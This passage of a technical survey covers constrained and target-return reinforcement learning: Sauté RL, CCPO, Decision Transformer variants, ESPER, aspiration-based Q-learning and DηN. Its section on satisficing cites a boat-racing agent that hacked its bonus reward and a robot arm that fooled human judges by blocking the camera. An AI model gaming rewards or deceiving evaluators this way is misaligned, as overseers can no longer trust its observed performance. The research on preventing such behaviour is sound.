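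A cleaner test would control the same quantity in both ways. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It replaces SAC's per-step entropy target with a target for the discounted sum of entropy over a whole trajectory, and uses a separate critic to estimate that sum. On a simulated humanoid, this raised the return from 11,786 to 12,542, but the paper doesn't report how closely the entropy met its target. The humanoid target was also 20 times the usual level, or −20 per action dimension if the usual level is −1. That corresponds to choosing each action from an interval about two billionths wide, so the policy may never have reached it.

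Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the one-variable model oscillates even with exact measurements. Entropy and KL divergence also have the advantage of being curved functions of the action probabilities. In the earlier example with a slow behavior (return 0) and a fast one (return 10), a 5% error in the cost multiplier could double the cost. If the target is instead an entropy of 0.5, the correct temperature is 7.2, and the only optimal policy at that temperature chooses the fast behavior 80% of the time. A temperature 10% too high raises the entropy only to 0.53.

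The reward-model experiments contradict the strict version of the explanation, that only quantities calculated from the policy are easy to hold at a target. The intent score comes from an outside classifier and is noisy, yet ξ-PPO approximately reached the target. With a true average of 0.48, the average of the 64 replies used for one multiplier update has a standard error of 0.06, or 13% of the target, although each round of training drew on 1,280 replies, which reduces the standard error to 0.014. A weaker version, that short episodes are easier than long ones, remains plausible, because each episode was a single reply rather than 1,000 steps of movement.

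Comparing ξ-PPO with All-PPO supports the curvature explanation for All-PPO's oscillation. Both methods used the same scores, the same model and the same kind of episodes, so measurement noise alone can't explain the oscillation. ξ-PPO minimizes the KL divergence from the original model, so each setting of the multipliers has a single best policy, at least in theory. All-PPO maximizes the same scores that its constraints hold down, as in the one-variable model where cost and return rise together. However, All-PPO's listed settings also include a KL target of 0.5, which would add some curvature, and the evidence of its oscillation comes from one run.

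## Policies that receive the remaining budget or target return as input

The multipliers and other weights discussed so far act only during training. The policy normally doesn't receive the cost limit or the cost incurred so far in the episode. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 hazard steps therefore acts the same way it would with all 25 left. If engineers add the remaining budget or the return target to the policy's inputs, the robot can adjust its behavior during the episode.

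### A budget that runs down during the episode

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add one number to the state, the remaining budget z. It starts at the cost limit d and changes at every step:

z ← (z − c)/γ

Here c is the cost of the step and γ is the discount factor for costs. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for Sauté in their experiments, so z is the limit d minus the cost so far. The network receives z as a fraction of d. With a limit of 25, a robot that has spent 10 steps in hazards has 15 left, so the input is 15/25, or 0.6. Once z falls below zero, every step receives a fixed penalty, −n, in place of its normal reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy without a multiplier.

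As n goes to infinity, the optimal policy stays within the limit in every episode, provided that some policy can. This is much stricter than a limit on the average. In the earlier example with a slow behavior (cost 0) and a fast one (cost 50), the robot could no longer choose between them with a coin toss. But if it can switch partway through an episode, it can go fast until its cost reaches 25 and then go slowly. Every episode then costs 25, and the return may be about as high as with the coin toss.

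In the Car Goal experiment, a simulated car starts at a random position and has to reach a goal next to an unsafe region. The cost limit was the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, about 20. The table covers episodes collected during training. One episode in ten has a cost at or above the 90% quantile, and one in a hundred has a cost at or above the 99% quantile.

| | Return | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
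|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID rule met the limit on average, but at least a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 48 or more, over twice the limit. Judging by the 90% quantiles, driving through the unsafe region probably incurs a cost of about 50. If so, roughly a quarter of the PID episodes went through it and the rest had almost no cost, so hardly any episode had a cost near the average.

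Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. Car Goal is a weak test of the difference because unconstrained TRPO already had an average cost of about 20, so the limit barely mattered and λ should have fallen towards zero under either update rule. On a robot-arm task with a limit of 10, unconstrained TRPO had an average cost of 18.2. The 99% quantile was 10.9 with PID and 14.9 with TRPO-Lagrangian, although neither method had converged.

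Sauté satisfied the limit on Car Goal by staying far below it, with a tracking error of about −19.8. The car could avoid the unsafe region with little loss of return, which was only 3% lower than with PID. Some episodes still exceeded the limit. At most 1% of episodes had any cost, so the mean cost of 0.22 implies that those episodes had an average cost of at least 22, above the limit of about 20.

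Sauté used nearly its whole budget on another task, a double pendulum problem that Sootla and colleagues designed so that a better return requires more cost. The limit was 40. With n = 1,000, the mean cost was 38.2, and the middle 90% of episodes had costs between 37.1 and 39.4. The reward encouraged higher cost, and the penalty kept it just below the limit. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit only on average, by favoring return from some starting positions and low cost from others.

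When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the inputs but kept the penalty, the double pendulum policy left much of its budget unused, which lowered the return. Removing the input made little difference on a simpler pendulum that always started from nearly the same position. Its episodes all use up the budget at about the same pace, so the state already indicates roughly how much is left.

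OmniSafe's comparison also found less extreme costs during training with a PPO version of Sauté than with PPO-Lagrangian. However, Sauté has no special protection against violations early in training, and Sootla and colleagues did not test it with several constraints.

### One network for many cost limits

The limit is the starting value of z, so a Sauté policy can receive a new limit without retraining. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some outlying episodes. Training with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 controlled these outliers better.

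Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the limit itself as the input. It stays the same throughout an episode, so the policy can adapt to a different limit but not to the cost already incurred. Their method, CCPO, trains critics that also receive the limit. For any limit d, it then calculates improved action probabilities:

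new probability ∝ old probability × exp((Q_R − λQ_C)/η)

Q_R and Q_C are the critics' estimates of future reward and cost, and η controls how far the new policy may move from the old one. CCPO finds λ and η for each limit by solving a small convex problem, so λ doesn't accumulate past violations. Finally, it trains one network to reproduce the calculated probabilities for many limits.

Yao and colleagues collected training data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policy at limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. At limits not used in training, CCPO's average excess was between 0.3 and 1.5 on four tasks and 3.3 on the fifth, an Ant running task. SAC with a multiplier had an average excess of 6.3 to 15.0, even though it received the limit as an extra input.

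Another approach combines the two policies trained at the nearest limits, with weights that depend on the new limit. This worked reasonably well for simple robots but poorly for a drone. In one drone task, a combination of TRPO-Lagrangian policies exceeded limits not used in training by 60 on average. With policies trained at six limits instead of three, the average excess across four tasks was still 12.5, compared with 0.7 for CCPO trained at three.

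The published curves show CCPO's cost changing smoothly with the limit, which is evidence that the input has an effect. But the average excess leaves out costs below the limit, so we can't tell how closely the cost matches each limit.

### Asking for a return

A policy can also receive a return target. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed this approach, called upside-down reinforcement learning, and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) developed a practical algorithm. The agent receives a command such as "earn 7 in the next 20 steps". Any 20-step stretch in the agent's own records that earned 7 is an example of how to carry out that command, whatever the agent was trying to do at the time. Supervised learning trains the network to predict the recorded action from the state and the command.

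The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. A recorded episode with rewards of 4, 1 and 5 has returns-to-go of 10, 6 and 5. When the agent is running, future rewards are unknown, so it starts with the requested return and subtracts each reward it receives. A request for 8 might go as follows.

| Step | Return-to-go before the step | Reward | Return-to-go after the step |
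|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The achieved return is 9, so the tracking error is +1, the negative of the final return-to-go. Subtracting each reward from the return-to-go gives the agent a chance to correct itself, because after a large reward it should choose actions that earn less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as closed-loop control. Aspiration-based Q-learning similarly passes the remaining aspiration to the next state.

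Srivastava and colleagues mainly wanted high returns, so they kept only the best episodes for training. They warn that the trained agent may not reliably follow commands for low returns, which appeared only early in training. Training an agent to reach moderate targets would require keeping the lower-return episodes too.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed datasets of recorded episodes. They used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next action from the returns-to-go, states and actions of the most recent steps. The transformer may not be essential, since according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small standard network with the same return input matches it on most of the robot datasets in D4RL, a widely used collection.

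### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues plotted achieved against requested return and found a strong correlation on every task. Achieved return nearly matched requested return on the video game Pong and for the HalfCheetah and Walker robots. The robot policies learned from "medium-replay" data, which contains everything an agent did while training to a medium level of skill. "Medium" data comes from a single policy at that level, and "medium-expert" data adds episodes from an expert.

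Later tests in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) found larger errors. They used seven equally spaced targets within each dataset's range of returns, rescaled so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest 100. Averaged over four robots, the Decision Transformer's absolute error was 12.7 with medium-replay data, 17.3 with medium-expert data and 28.5 with medium data. An agent that always achieved a return of 50, whatever the target, would have an error of 28.6. Medium data probably gives poor results because it comes from one policy, whose narrow range of returns makes it hard for a network to learn how behavior should vary with the target.

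On Ant with medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer overshot every target. Its return-to-go fell at a nearly constant rate to well below zero, so the robot kept collecting reward after it had reached its target. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the network's attention weights, which determine how much each input contributes to the result. The states received nearly all the weight and the return-to-go very little. Their version, RADT, processes the returns-to-go separately so that the network can't ignore them. It reduced the error between actual and target return on Ant from 23.2 to 3.5, and the average error with medium data from 28.5 to 20.0.

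Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested a wider range of targets. They measured the root-mean-square difference between requested and achieved scores, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The table includes their method, Q-Align DT, and QT, which trains a Decision Transformer to choose actions with a high estimated value.

| | Decision Transformer | RADT | QT | Q-Align DT |
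|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 10.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 18.9 | 10.2 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| Average of nine datasets | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that ignored them and always scored 50 would have an error of 28.9. The Decision Transformer and QT did no better than this on HalfCheetah with medium data, so the target had almost no effect on them. An agent that always scored 100 would have an error of 57.7, so QT's error of 63.7 on Walker2d suggests that it aimed for the maximum score regardless of the target. Training an agent both to maximize value and to match a target can destroy its ability to track the target.

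Unreachable targets also add to the error. With medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer's best score on HalfCheetah is 36.6. If its return matched every target up to that score and stayed level beyond it, its error would still be 29.1, close to the measured 30.9. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that returns matched targets well on the same data. RADT's error of 50.2 is too large to come from a return that levels off, so its return probably collapsed when the targets went beyond the data. Tanaka and colleagues, who kept the targets within the data, measured an error of 1.8 for RADT on this dataset.

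To make the policy's actions depend on the requested return, Q-Align DT changes the request slightly during training and uses a critic to compare the resulting actions. It applies a penalty when a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The penalty enforces only the order of the actions, while imitating the recorded episodes ties each request to an actual level of return. On HalfCheetah with medium data, Q-Align DT's best score is 65.3, and its inability to reach targets above that score would alone cause an error of 11.8. The measured error is 12.4, so the method closely tracked the targets it could reach.

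Yang and Zhang also used the requested return to control speed in a task where HalfCheetah has to run at a given speed. Q-Align DT had an average return of −142 without further training, while five other methods trained on the same data had returns between −755 and −1,299. Yang and Zhang also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that Q-Align DT chooses the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return goes to infinity. A target set far too high would therefore make it maximize estimated value instead of tracking the target.

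Giving the policy a target as input also works for cost. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the actual cost followed the target cost closely and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest cost in the data, the actual cost leveled off. In this range, a simpler imitation method that also received the target cost as input did worse, with sharply higher cost on one task and lower return on the others.

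### Luck in the data

The robot simulations and Atari games in these tests are nearly deterministic, so an agent can usually repeat a recorded return by repeating the recorded actions. In a random environment, a high return may have been luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice of three actions that appear equally often in the data. The first always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The third is a gamble that never earns exactly 1.

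When asked for a return of 1, the agent imitates the episodes that earned 1. The safe action produced two thirds of them and the first gamble produced one third. The agent therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is (2/3) × 1 − (1/3) × 2.5 = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

The general formula, which *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives from Bayes' rule, is:

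P(action | return R) = P(action) × P(R | action) / P(R)

These probabilities also depend on the current state. The formula favors actions that often led to exactly R in the past, regardless of what other returns they led to. Aspiration-based agents instead target a level of expected return. Subtracting each reward from the target corrects for luck earlier in the episode, but the agent may still choose actions that need later luck to reach the target.

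Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a bound on the shortfall for an agent with unlimited data that subtracts each reward from its target:

requested return − expected return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

H is the number of steps in an episode, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε at each step, and at least a fraction α of recorded episodes from each starting state achieved the requested return. In a deterministic environment, ε is zero and the agent achieves the requested return. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.05 and 10 steps, the bound on the shortfall is 2.2 out of a possible 10. With 1,000 steps, the bound is 22,000, but the return can't exceed 1,000. The guarantee is therefore useless for long episodes, even if the environment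 is only slightly random.

One of their examples shows that choosing a different target may not help. A good action has a 99% chance of earning a return of 1, and a bad action has a 1% chance, but the recorded agent chose the bad action 99% of the time. Each action therefore produced half of the successful episodes. When asked for a return of 1, the new agent chooses evenly between the two actions and earns 0.5 on average. The only other return in the data is 0, and asking for that leads almost always to the bad action.

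Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups recorded episodes by what the agent did and not by how lucky it was. It labels each episode with its group's average return instead of its own, and trains the agent on these labels. To keep luck out of the grouping, ESPER trains a second network to predict the next state from the current state, the action and the group, and adjusts the grouping so that knowing the group doesn't improve these predictions. In the example with three actions, each action would form its own group, so a request for a return of 1 would select only the safe action.

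One test of ESPER used a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a certain tile and 0 otherwise, so the target return is the requested probability of winning. ESPER won between 30% and 80% of games depending on the target, and its win rate was close to the one requested. The Decision Transformer won about 60% at best, and training it on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them made no difference. However, ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its grouping step can be sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

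## Aspiration-based Q-learning

The Decision Transformer and related methods learn to reach a requested return by imitating recorded episodes. Aspiration-based Q-learning instead builds on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the return that each action leads to. An ordinary Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimate, while an aspiration-based agent chooses actions so that its expected return equals a requested level.

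### Reasons to stop at a level

*Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle around collecting bonuses instead of racing. The bonuses were only a proxy for racing well, and an agent that maximized them did not race well. Dumas cites a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, maximizing a reward that misses part of what people want can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. Learning the reward from human judgments doesn't remove the problem. In one experiment, a robot arm fooled some of its human judges by moving between an object and the camera, which made it look as if it had grasped the object.

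*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* goes further and doubts that a safe objective exists, since people have never agreed on their values. Even if they did, it might be impossible to write the objective down or to verify that an agent follows it. The project therefore works on the hypothesis that a highly capable agent must not maximize any function of the state of the world. It also assumes that engineers must hard-code the rule for choosing actions rather than let it emerge from training. Q-learning fits the second requirement better than the Decision Transformer because its network only supplies estimates, which a fixed rule turns into actions.

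Satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in 1956, still allows an agent to maximize, so Dumas requires the expected return to equal the target. This limits how much reward the agent collects, but not how it collects it. The boat, for example, could reach half the maximum score by circling for half the time. Many policies reach the same expected return, so Dima and colleagues propose that the agent choose among them by other criteria, such as staying close to human behavior or avoiding states from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against maximizing these criteria too, and suggest some randomness, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

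### Planning with a known model

If the agent has a correct model of its environment, Dima and colleagues' algorithm can meet any achievable target on average. With a single target, the agent first works backwards from the end of the episode to find the lowest and highest expected return still available from each state (V_min and V_max) and after each action (Q_min and Q_max).

It then keeps track of an aspiration E, the return it should still collect on average. For each action, it moves E to the nearest value within that action's range. If an action's range contains E, the agent can simply take that action. Otherwise it picks one action with a value below E and one with a value above E, and randomizes between them:

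probability of the higher action = (E − E_low)/(E_high − E_low)

The chosen action may lead to several different states, each with its own range of possible returns. The agent calculates where the action's aspiration, E_a, lies within the action's range, and aims for the same relative position φ in the next state s′:

φ = (E_a − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min)

E′ = V_min(s′) + φ(V_max(s′) − V_min(s′))

Suppose a household robot should bring home 21 apples on average. It can stay at home or go to the market, which is open half the time. At the market it can buy two to five crates of 10 apples. If the market is closed, it can buy one or two crates at a nearby shop. Depending on how many crates it buys, the trip yields 15 to 35 apples on average. The target of 21 lies within this range, 30% of the way up, so the robot goes and then aims for the 30% point of the range available at the market or the shop.

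| | Fewest apples | Most apples | Aspiration | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 15 | 35 | 21 | |
| Market open | 20 | 50 | 29 | 30 apples with probability 90%, otherwise 20 |
| Market closed | 10 | 20 | 13 | 20 apples with probability 30%, otherwise 10 |

The average of 29 and 13 is 21. If the robot had instead kept aiming for 21 after leaving home, it would have averaged 21 at the market but could have bought only 20 at the shop, for an overall average of 20.5.

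Rescaling works because averaging preserves relative positions. Q_min is the average of the reward plus V_min(s′) over the possible next states, and Q_max is the same average with V_max(s′). If the agent's expected return is 30% of the way from V_min(s′) to V_max(s′) in every next state, its expected return for the action is 30% of the way from Q_min to Q_max, which matches its aspiration.

The proof by Dima and colleagues requires a correct model, an achievable target, and a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. Their general version handles several quantities at once, such as buying 10 pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. It replaces the minimizing and maximizing policies with a slightly larger set of reference policies. The computation needed to prepare an episode grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

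The guarantee covers the average, not each trip. The robot returns with 30 apples on 45% of trips, 20 apples on 20% and 10 apples on 35%. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce this spread.

The agent behaves more extremely when the target is outside every action's range. With a target of 12, staying at home yields too little and going yields at least 15. The robot goes with probability 80% and then buys as little as it can, so it acts like a minimizer for the rest of the episode. More moderate reference policies would avoid this, but they narrow the range of targets the agent can guarantee.

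### Learning the values

Dumas tried to do the same without a model, in an internship project that Heitzig supervised. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The deep version, DQN, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and trains it on stored past steps.

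The simplest change is to replace the maximum with a point between the lowest and highest estimates:

r + γ[min Q(s′, ·) + φ(max Q(s′, ·) − min Q(s′, ·))]

With φ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with φ = 0 the agent minimizes its return. Dumas reports that another intern proved that the tabular version converges for every φ. But φ doesn't determine the return in a predictable way. In one of Dumas's examples, the agent reaches a second state with probability φ and receives an average return of 20φ there, so its expected return is 20φ². At φ = 0.5 that is 5, a quarter of the maximum rather than half.

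A constant φ can also make the agent more random than necessary. If the agent can earn 0 or 2 in each of two steps and has a target total of 2, it could earn 2 in one step and 0 in the other. With a constant φ of 0.5, it instead chooses 0 or 2 with equal probability at each step, so its total is 0 or 4 half the time.

To reach a stated return, the agent therefore needs an aspiration, which Dumas writes as ℵ (aleph), and a rule for updating it. Dumas tried two rules in addition to the constant φ.

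| Rule | Aspiration in the next state |
|---|---|
| Constant φ | A fixed fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest Q |
| Hard update | (ℵ − r)/γ |
| Aspiration rescaling | A fraction (Q − Q_low)/(Q_high − Q_low) of the way from the lowest to the highest Q |

The hard update subtracts each reward from the target, as the Decision Transformer does with its return-to-go, and can leave the agent with an aspiration it can't meet. In another of Dumas's examples, the target is 10 and the first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one, the agent has already earned 15 and can't lose any of it. In the other, it can still finish with exactly 10. The average return is 12.5, even though the agent knows all the rewards in advance.

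Aspiration rescaling follows the same idea as the planning algorithm but needs three networks. The first estimates Q for the agent's own policy. The other two estimate Q_low and Q_high, which are the reward plus the lowest and highest values, respectively, that the first network assigns to any action in the next state. In planning, the agent computes fixed ranges before it acts, but here the ranges depend on the first network, which depends on a policy that uses the ranges, so errors in one can spread to the others. Dumas added a smoothing parameter to stop φ from jumping between extremes.

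### Bandits, a boat race and an empty room

Dumas tested the deep versions in three small environments. In the bandit task, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed average reward plus random noise. In the boat race, it moves on a grid, earning 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and losing 1 for every other move. In the empty room, it must reach a goal, where it receives its only reward, which is larger if it arrives quickly. Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy had a return of 1, and averaged most results over ten training runs with 100 evaluation episodes each.

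With a constant φ, the return rose in proportion to φ in the bandit task, where actions don't affect later states. In the boat race, it seemed to rise with the square of φ. The empty room gave a similar but noisier curve, with a drop at φ = 1, where the method is ordinary DQN. DQN was unstable in this room, and Dumas had no time to tune it, so poor tracking there isn't necessarily caused by the aspiration.

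Aspiration rescaling was less stable than the hard update. Early in training, the networks underestimated the returns. In the bandit task, this led the agent to settle into a policy that missed the target as random exploration faded. Dumas tried adding the difference between the old aspiration and the estimated Q-value to the new aspiration. This offset the underestimation, but while the estimates were still low, the difference was so large that the agent maximized its reward regardless of the target.

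Dumas then blended the two rules in different proportions and measured the error over ten targets for each setting. The agent performed well only with a blend close to the pure hard update, and the effect of smoothing was hard to predict. The theory suggests the opposite ranking, since only rescaling guarantees the right average when the estimates are correct.

Dumas's explanation is that a maximizing agent only needs to rank the actions correctly, while rescaling needs accurate value estimates. The hard update also uses these estimates, but it can partly recover from errors because it subtracts the rewards the agent actually receives. An agent that collects too much at first can stop once it has passed its target, if the environment allows it. In the empty room, the agent can't correct itself this way because the only reward comes at the end.

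The last experiment supports this explanation. Dumas trained two networks with different constant values of φ, then used them as the lower and upper bounds for rescaling. This removes the dependence on a third network and lets the agent accept a new target without retraining. After 100,000 steps in the bandit task and the boat race, both networks had reached their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low. Training for a million steps did not change the hard update's results, but it allowed rescaling to match them. Better estimates therefore improved tracking even though the two policies had stopped changing.

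This version still did poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspected that the two networks had learned about different places, because the lower-bound agent mostly stayed in a corner while the upper-bound agent headed for the exit. Each network's estimates would then be unreliable where the other agent had been. Dumas proposed continuing to train both networks while the combined agent acts, but hadn't tested this.

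Dumas plots the results but doesn't tabulate requested and achieved returns, and concludes that the method is promising for bandits but not stable enough to replace ordinary DQN. The experiments measured only return, so they don't show whether a moderate target reduces reward hacking. SatisfIA later switched to planning with a known model, which worked much better according to *Informal introduction*. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments suggesting that agents can learn the required values for a single target, but give no figures. SatisfIA's project page lists reinforcement learning among its methods but doesn't report how closely any neural agent met its target.

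### Targets in CartPole

Halbig's bachelor's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Targeting Arbitrary Expected Rewards*, reports more success with DQN on a simpler task. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 for every step until the pole falls. Halbig drew a new target between 50 and 250 for each training episode.

The first version uses the target only when choosing an action, picking the action whose expected total is closest to the target. It missed the target by an average of 0.2. The second version gives the network the remaining difference as an input and changes the reward so that the network predicts how far the agent will end up from its target. It missed by an average of 1.5, or 0.5 when Halbig also used curriculum learning, which orders training from easier to harder tasks. The first version, and the second with the curriculum, could also reach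 targets of about 3,000, far beyond the range used in training.

These errors are small, but CartPole is a favorable test because its rewards are completely predictable and the agent can end the episode by letting the pole fall at the right moment. Both versions also account for the reward collected so far, which fits Dumas's finding that the hard update was the more reliable rule.

An aspiration level in a neural agent doesn't always act as a ceiling. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, use one to decide how much a DQN agent should explore. In CartPole they set the overall level ℵ_G to 195, with episodes limited to 200 steps. The level in each state is:

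ℵ(s) = βℵ_G + (1 − β) max Q(s, ·)

Here β is the relative shortfall of the agent's recent average return, limited to between 0 and 1. At an average return of 97.5, β is 0.5 and the agent still explores a lot. Once the average reaches 195, β is zero, the aspiration level equals the highest action value, and the agent favors the action with that value. The method has no mechanism for lowering the return if it goes above 195. Tsuboya and colleagues report that their agent learned faster than standard DQN and reached equal or higher returns, but these results don't measure how well it could hold its return at a given level.

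Çiftçi (2025) also uses a "good enough" objective to aid maximization. The method, Sat-EnQ, first trains several small networks with a limit on how fast their value estimates can grow. It then combines them into a larger network, which it trains to maximize return in the usual way.

### Requested and achieved scores in Pong

The most detailed tracking figures for a value-learning agent come from outside SatisfIA. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent called DηN, whose network receives the state and the remaining gap to the requested return. For each action, the network predicts the whole distribution of future returns, not just the average. The agent picks the action with the smallest expected distance between the final return and the target.

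This goal differs from an aspiration about the average. Suppose one action earns 0, another earns 10, and the target is 7. An aspiration-based agent takes the second action 70% of the time and averages 7. DηN would always take the second action, because missing by 3 is better than missing by 7, and would average 10. Unlike an agent that only needs the right average, DηN also has a reason to keep reducing the chance of a miss, however small that chance already is. DηN still maximizes a function of what happens in the world, which SatisfIA's working hypothesis rules out.

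Ávila Pires and colleagues requested eight returns between −8 and 7 from an agent on a small grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. The average miss was at most 0.15, partly because discounting makes some returns impossible to achieve exactly. When they requested returns that the agent had already produced, it missed by no more than about 0.03.

They then trained DηN on the video game Pong, where the agent gains a point by getting the ball past its opponent and loses one when the opponent does the same. The table gives discounted returns, averaged over 12 training runs.

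| Requested return | Achieved return | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every target except a return of 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of such high returns. To get the other results, they had to recalculate stored episodes as if the agent had started with different targets, which gave the network more varied examples. They also cut episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With their discount factor, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the return by only 0.32, and after a minute by 0.07, so the agent would have had little influence on its return for most of a full game.

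In another grid task, DηN had to collect at least a certain amount and finish quickly. When the minimum was 1, 2 or 3, it collected 1.41, 2.47 and 3.62 on average. When the penalty for falling short was ten times as large, it collected 3.38, 4.75 and 5.83, and took longer to finish in each case. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the excess to small errors in the predicted returns. The penalty magnifies any predicted shortfall, so the agent keeps collecting after it has enough.

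## From a cost limit to a return target

Few experiments have trained value-learning agents to reach a return target, and the most demanding of them used a shortened game of Pong. There is much more evidence on cost limits, but it applies to a return target T only where the same mechanism causes the error, which depends on how the training objective includes the target. The squared-error design minimizes the squared distance between T and the expected return J. The constrained design optimizes another objective, such as low energy use, subject to J = T. The derivations below are our own unless we name a source.

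### Minimizing the squared error

The squared-error design minimizes ½(J − T)², which has the gradient (J − T)∇J. With θ for the network's weights and η for the step size, one training step is:

θ ← θ − η(J − T)∇J

This update is an ordinary step towards higher return, multiplied by T − J, where T is the target and J is the current return. With a target of 50, the weight is 10 at a return of 40 and 2 at a return of 48. At a return of 55 the weight is −5, so training lowers the return.

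In the squared-error design, the correction depends only on the current error. A cost multiplier λ has to accumulate past errors because the reward keeps pushing the cost up, even at the limit, and λ must stay positive to offset that pressure. The squared-error design has no opposing reward, so the correct weight at the target is zero. With exact measurements and very small steps, the return approaches the target T without crossing it, which eliminates the multiplier's oscillation.

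Larger steps can still overshoot. If ∇J hardly changes during a step, the step multiplies the error by 1 − η‖∇J‖². The table shows what happens to an initial error of +10.

| η‖∇J‖² | Factor | Error after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −5, 2.5, −1.3, 0.6 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −15, 22.5, −33.8, 50.6 |

A step size that works early in training may fail later because the gradient's length changes. If η‖∇J‖² is 0.6 and the gradient then doubles in length, the factor 1 − η‖∇J‖² goes from 0.4 to −1.4 and the error starts to grow. Multiplying all rewards and the target by 10 makes η‖∇J‖² a hundred times as large.

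Common algorithms can also keep the steps from shrinking as the error shrinks. TRPO normally moves as far as its trust region allows, and PPO usually rescales the advantages in each batch, so a step can be about as long at an error of 1 as at an error of 50. If every step changes the return by 4, an error of +1 becomes −3, then +1 again, and keeps alternating indefinitely. To prevent this, an engineer would have to shorten the steps as the error shrinks.

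Delay can also bring oscillation back. Return estimates are noisy, so it is natural to smooth them, but a running average retains old errors, much as an integral term does. Suppose each new measurement has a weight of 5% in the average, as in the controller that Stooke and colleagues used for costs, and each training step changes the return by a tenth of the smoothed error. A return that starts 10 above the target then falls to about 6.6 below it before turning back.

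Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, arrive at a related structure from theory. They show that no fixed reward for each state and action can express goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state. The squared error is such a goal, since any fixed multiple of the original reward would make the agent either maximize or minimize its return. They turn these problems into a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other sets the reward. For the squared error, the game rests on this identity:

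½(J − T)² = max over μ of [μ(J − T) − ½μ²]

The second player's best choice is μ = J − T, which recovers the original gradient. If that player instead learns μ gradually, μ behaves exactly like the running average, and the return can show damped oscillations.

The policy must also change gradually. If engineers trained it to completion at each weight, it would maximize return whenever the weight was positive and minimize return whenever the weight was negative. Training would then alternate between these extremes, as in the two-policy example with a cost limit.

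### Pursuing another objective at the target

Many policies can have the same expected return, and the squared-error design doesn't choose among them. The constrained design does, by maximizing a second objective F subject to J = T. Its Lagrangian and multiplier update are:

L = F − λ(J − T)

λ ← λ + α(J − T)

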